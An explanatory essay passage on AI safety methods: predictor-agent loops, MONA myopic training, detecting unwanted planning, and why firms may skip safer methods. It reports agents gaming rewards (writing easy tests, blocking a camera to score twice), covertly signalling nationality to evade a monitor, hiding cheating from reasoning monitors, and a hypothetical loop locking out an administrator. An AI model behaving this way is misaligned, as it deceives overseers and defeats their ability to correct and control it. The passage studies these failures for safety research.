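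Even a perfect predictor can become part of an agent, and the program that does this can be very short:

1. Give the predictor a goal and a record of what has happened so far.
2. Ask how likely the goal is to succeed after each available action.
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
4. Add the result to the record and start again.

Suppose the goal is to keep a website online until Friday, and an administrator intends to take it down on Thursday. The predictor gives these estimates:

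| Action | Chance the site stays online | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5% | 0.1% |
| Ask the administrator to wait | 60% | 0.1% |
| Lock the administrator out | 95% | 30% |

The program locks the administrator out. The preference about the website is in step 3, not in the predictor, whose estimates may all be unbiased. If the lockout fails, the next predictions will take this into account and the program will try something else, as a planner would.

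Bengio and colleagues recognise that a user could build such a loop on purpose or by accident, for example by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and then doing it. They propose that the predictor also check each action. If the program rejects any action with more than a 1 per cent chance of serious harm, it will ask the administrator to wait. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which separate code handles searching and tool use, and a guardrail withholds answers that seem too risky. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining a predictor of this kind with independent verification and operational controls.

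This arrangement lets people read the goal and the safety rule in the code, which they can't do with a network's weights. But a limit on each action's risk doesn't limit the total risk. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one does so is about 63 per cent. Bengio also thinks the predictor must be at least as smart as the agent it checks, so a company would need a second top-quality system.

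The technical problem for tools and predictors is to make them very capable without hidden goals, and nobody has shown that this is impossible. Preventing people from turning them into agents is a separate problem. Anyone with access to a good enough predictor can write code that runs it in a loop as an agent, and many will have a commercial reason to do so.

### Rewarding steps by their prospects

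Developers who do want agents can limit what training rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for the rewards that follow it:

credit for an action = reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the reward after that + …

Myopic training sets γ, the discount rate, to zero, so an action gets credit only for its immediate reward. Training then does not reinforce an action for making a later reward easier to obtain. But on its own, it also does not reinforce useful preparation, such as testing a program before delivering it.

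Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, add back some foresight by having an overseer judge each action's prospects:

credit for an action = reward now + overseer's approval

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The overseer may be a person, a program or another model, and can consider effects any distance into the future. But it must judge whether an action seems likely to help before seeing the results. The agent can therefore learn long plans whose steps make sense to the overseer, but it gets no extra credit for a step whose only advantage is a later reward that the overseer did not foresee.

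The Google DeepMind researchers tested this in three settings where an agent could get more reward by cheating over several steps. In each, they trained one agent with MONA and another with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both.

In the first setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. This grade had a weight of 0.1, compared with 1 for passing the tests. Suppose easy and thorough tests both get full marks from the grader, but the program passes all the easy tests and only 60 per cent of the thorough ones. Ordinary training then gives a reward of 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for easy tests and 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 for thorough ones. MONA gives 0.1 for either at the test-writing step, so the model gains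 nothing by making the tests easy.

The results followed this pattern in ten training runs of each kind. The ordinary agent earned high rewards by writing tests that were correct but too simple, and its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agent earned less reward but wrote better programs.

In the second setting, the model had to rewrite each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten version whether to grant the loan. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while whether the applicant's income exceeded their spending predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

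Both agents learned to avoid the monitor's penalties, which fell below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the ordinary agent signalled nationality through the tone of its summaries, and so scored higher than it could have without using nationality. A Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 got a favourable summary, while an otherwise identical English teacher got a more doubtful one. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply. The same change caused no sharp fall for the MONA agent, which scored about as well as possible without knowing nationality.

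The third setting was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each step. The game was supposed to end when the camera detected the first box going in. The agent could score twice by blocking the camera with a box, and the second point made up for as many as 100 extra steps. Agents that looked far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. When the researchers added errors to the overseer's approval, some agents had to look further ahead to do the task. Even with large errors, though, the researchers could find a planning horizon that gave good results without cheating.

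These were small tests. Two had only two steps, and the third used no language model. They show that MONA can work when the overseer's judgement is good enough, but not that anyone can supply such judgement for a month of scientific research.

### What MONA costs and leaves in place

MONA discourages good strategies that the overseer undervalues. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which top players at first thought was a mistake. An overseer with their judgement would have marked it down. The researchers prove that MONA can produce an optimal agent if the approval is perfect, and that an agent trained on an expert's accurate estimates of future reward will do at least as well as the expert. MONA agents can therefore exceed human performance, but they will normally earn less measured reward than agents trained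 in the ordinary way.

Approval may also take more work to provide. A program can check once whether finished software works, while MONA may need a judgement on each of several hundred steps. The researchers suggest letting AI systems supply some of these judgements. They also tested a shortcut on the loan applications, in which another model finished the task and the agent's first step was rewarded according to the result. The agent again learned to signal nationality, because its reward once more depended on what happened later.

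MONA doesn't stop an agent from cheating in a single step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognised the tests and returned the expected answers. It could also learn to make bad actions sound promising to the overseer. Developers therefore need to keep each step small enough to judge and too short for the agent to do unacceptable harm.

The best objection to relying on MONA is that short-sighted training doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent. A language model trained to predict one token at a time can write coherent paragraphs, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that a myopically trained agent may likewise pursue longer strategies. Pretraining may already have taught the agent to plan and given it a model of the world. The theorem about short-sighted agents doesn't rule out such a model. Working out which step an overseer will approve could itself take planning.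 Farquhar and colleagues' claim is compatible with this objection, because they say only that MONA removes the reward for a certain kind of harmful plan, not the agent's ability to make one.

That could still be very useful. If an agent can plan but has never gained anything from plans its overseer wouldn't understand, it has less reason to develop a habit of making them. But MONA influences what an agent plans for, so it wouldn't prevent planning even if it worked. The main obstacle to using it is that it reduces performance. In January 2025 the researchers advised against using it on the systems of the time, because those systems couldn't yet do enough damage to justify that loss.

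### Finding unwanted planning and removing it

Developers could instead train a system in the usual way, check it for unwanted planning and retrain it if they find any. This requires them to be able to detect the planning. Tests of behaviour alone can miss a system that behaves well for the wrong reasons, as Barez, Wu and colleagues warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

Researchers have found plans inside a Sokoban-playing network and a few language models, but they knew what to look for, such as a route or a rhyme. A developer worried about unwanted planning may not know what the goal is or when it would matter. Since most agents are supposed to plan, a detector also has to distinguish a plan to finish the job from a plan to satisfy whoever checks the work, and a verifier's score doesn't show which plan the agent followed.

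It is also hard to measure how well a detector works. Researchers need to test it on systems that they know contain the unwanted planning, and they usually have to create these systems themselves. The detector may then learn to recognise these artificial examples and miss planning that arises unintentionally.

Even a fairly good detector can mislead. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of systems with unwanted planning and never raises a false alarm. A company keeps training new systems until one passes. If half of all training runs produce the problem, about 9 per cent of the systems that pass will have it. If 95 per cent of runs produce it, the figure is about 66 per cent, because clean systems are then rarer than the ones the detector misses.

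Training directly against the detector is riskier. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each success, and succeeds 70 per cent of the time if it plans in some forbidden way and 50 per cent if it doesn't. If developers subtract 0.3 from its average reward for visible signs of such planning, its average reward is 0.4 when it plans visibly, 0.5 when it doesn't plan this way, and 0.7 when it plans without visible signs. Training strengthens whatever scores best, so it may remove only the signs of planning, even if the agent doesn't intend to hide anything.

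Farquhar and colleagues compare this to weak antibiotics, which kill the vulnerable bacteria and leave the resistant ones. There is also direct evidence from OpenAI, where Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that penalising a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning could produce a model that still cheated but no longer wrote about it. The loan experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears, because in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still signalled nationality covertly. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

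A common reply is that developers should keep their best detectors out of training and use them only as an alarm. This helps because training then provides no direct signal about how to satisfy the detector. When the alarm goes off, developers can look for the cause, such as a badly chosen reward, and correct it. But if they only make small changes until the alarm stops, they are still selecting for systems that don't set it off.

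Better tools for understanding neural networks might solve the problem by identifying the computation that does the planning. Barez and colleagues write that it is unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests miss. Even then, removing unwanted planning would be difficult, because the same machinery may also produce the plans that customers want. Unlike the other strategies, this one is held back mainly by a lack of technical knowledge, since no reliable test for unwanted planning is available today at any price.

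### Why a workable method might go unused

A company may reject a safer training method even when the world would benefit overall. Carlsmith discusses this as a problem of externalities, which are costs that fall on other people. Suppose a safer method would cost a company $1 billion in lost sales and reduce the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth $10 billion to the world. But if the company could lose at most $50 billion in the disaster, the reduction is worth at most $0.5 billion to the company. This is less than the $1 billion in lost sales, so the company has a financial reason to take the risk.

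Competition makes this worse, even for companies that take the danger seriously. If customers move to whichever agent finishes the most work, a company that accepts slower or less inventive agents may lose far more than the direct cost of the method. It may also doubt that its restraint will make anyone safer, since its rivals will sell the riskier agents anyway.

The pressure varies between markets. A predictor may be enough for a firm that designs medicines, because the experiments take months and people have to approve them anyway, whereas a firm that defends computer networks needs decisions in seconds. Customers might also pay more for a restrained agent after an expensive accident, particularly if the law makes them liable for what their agents do.

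Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures are not enough and also call for legislation and international treaties. Rules that bind every company would reduce the competitive disadvantage of using a safer method, but some rules are easier to enforce than others. An inspector can usually see whether a company lets a system act without human approval. The inspector would need access to the training code and records to check whether the company trained the system with MONA. A rule against unwanted planning inside the network would be almost impossible to enforce until someone invents a reliable way to detect such planning.
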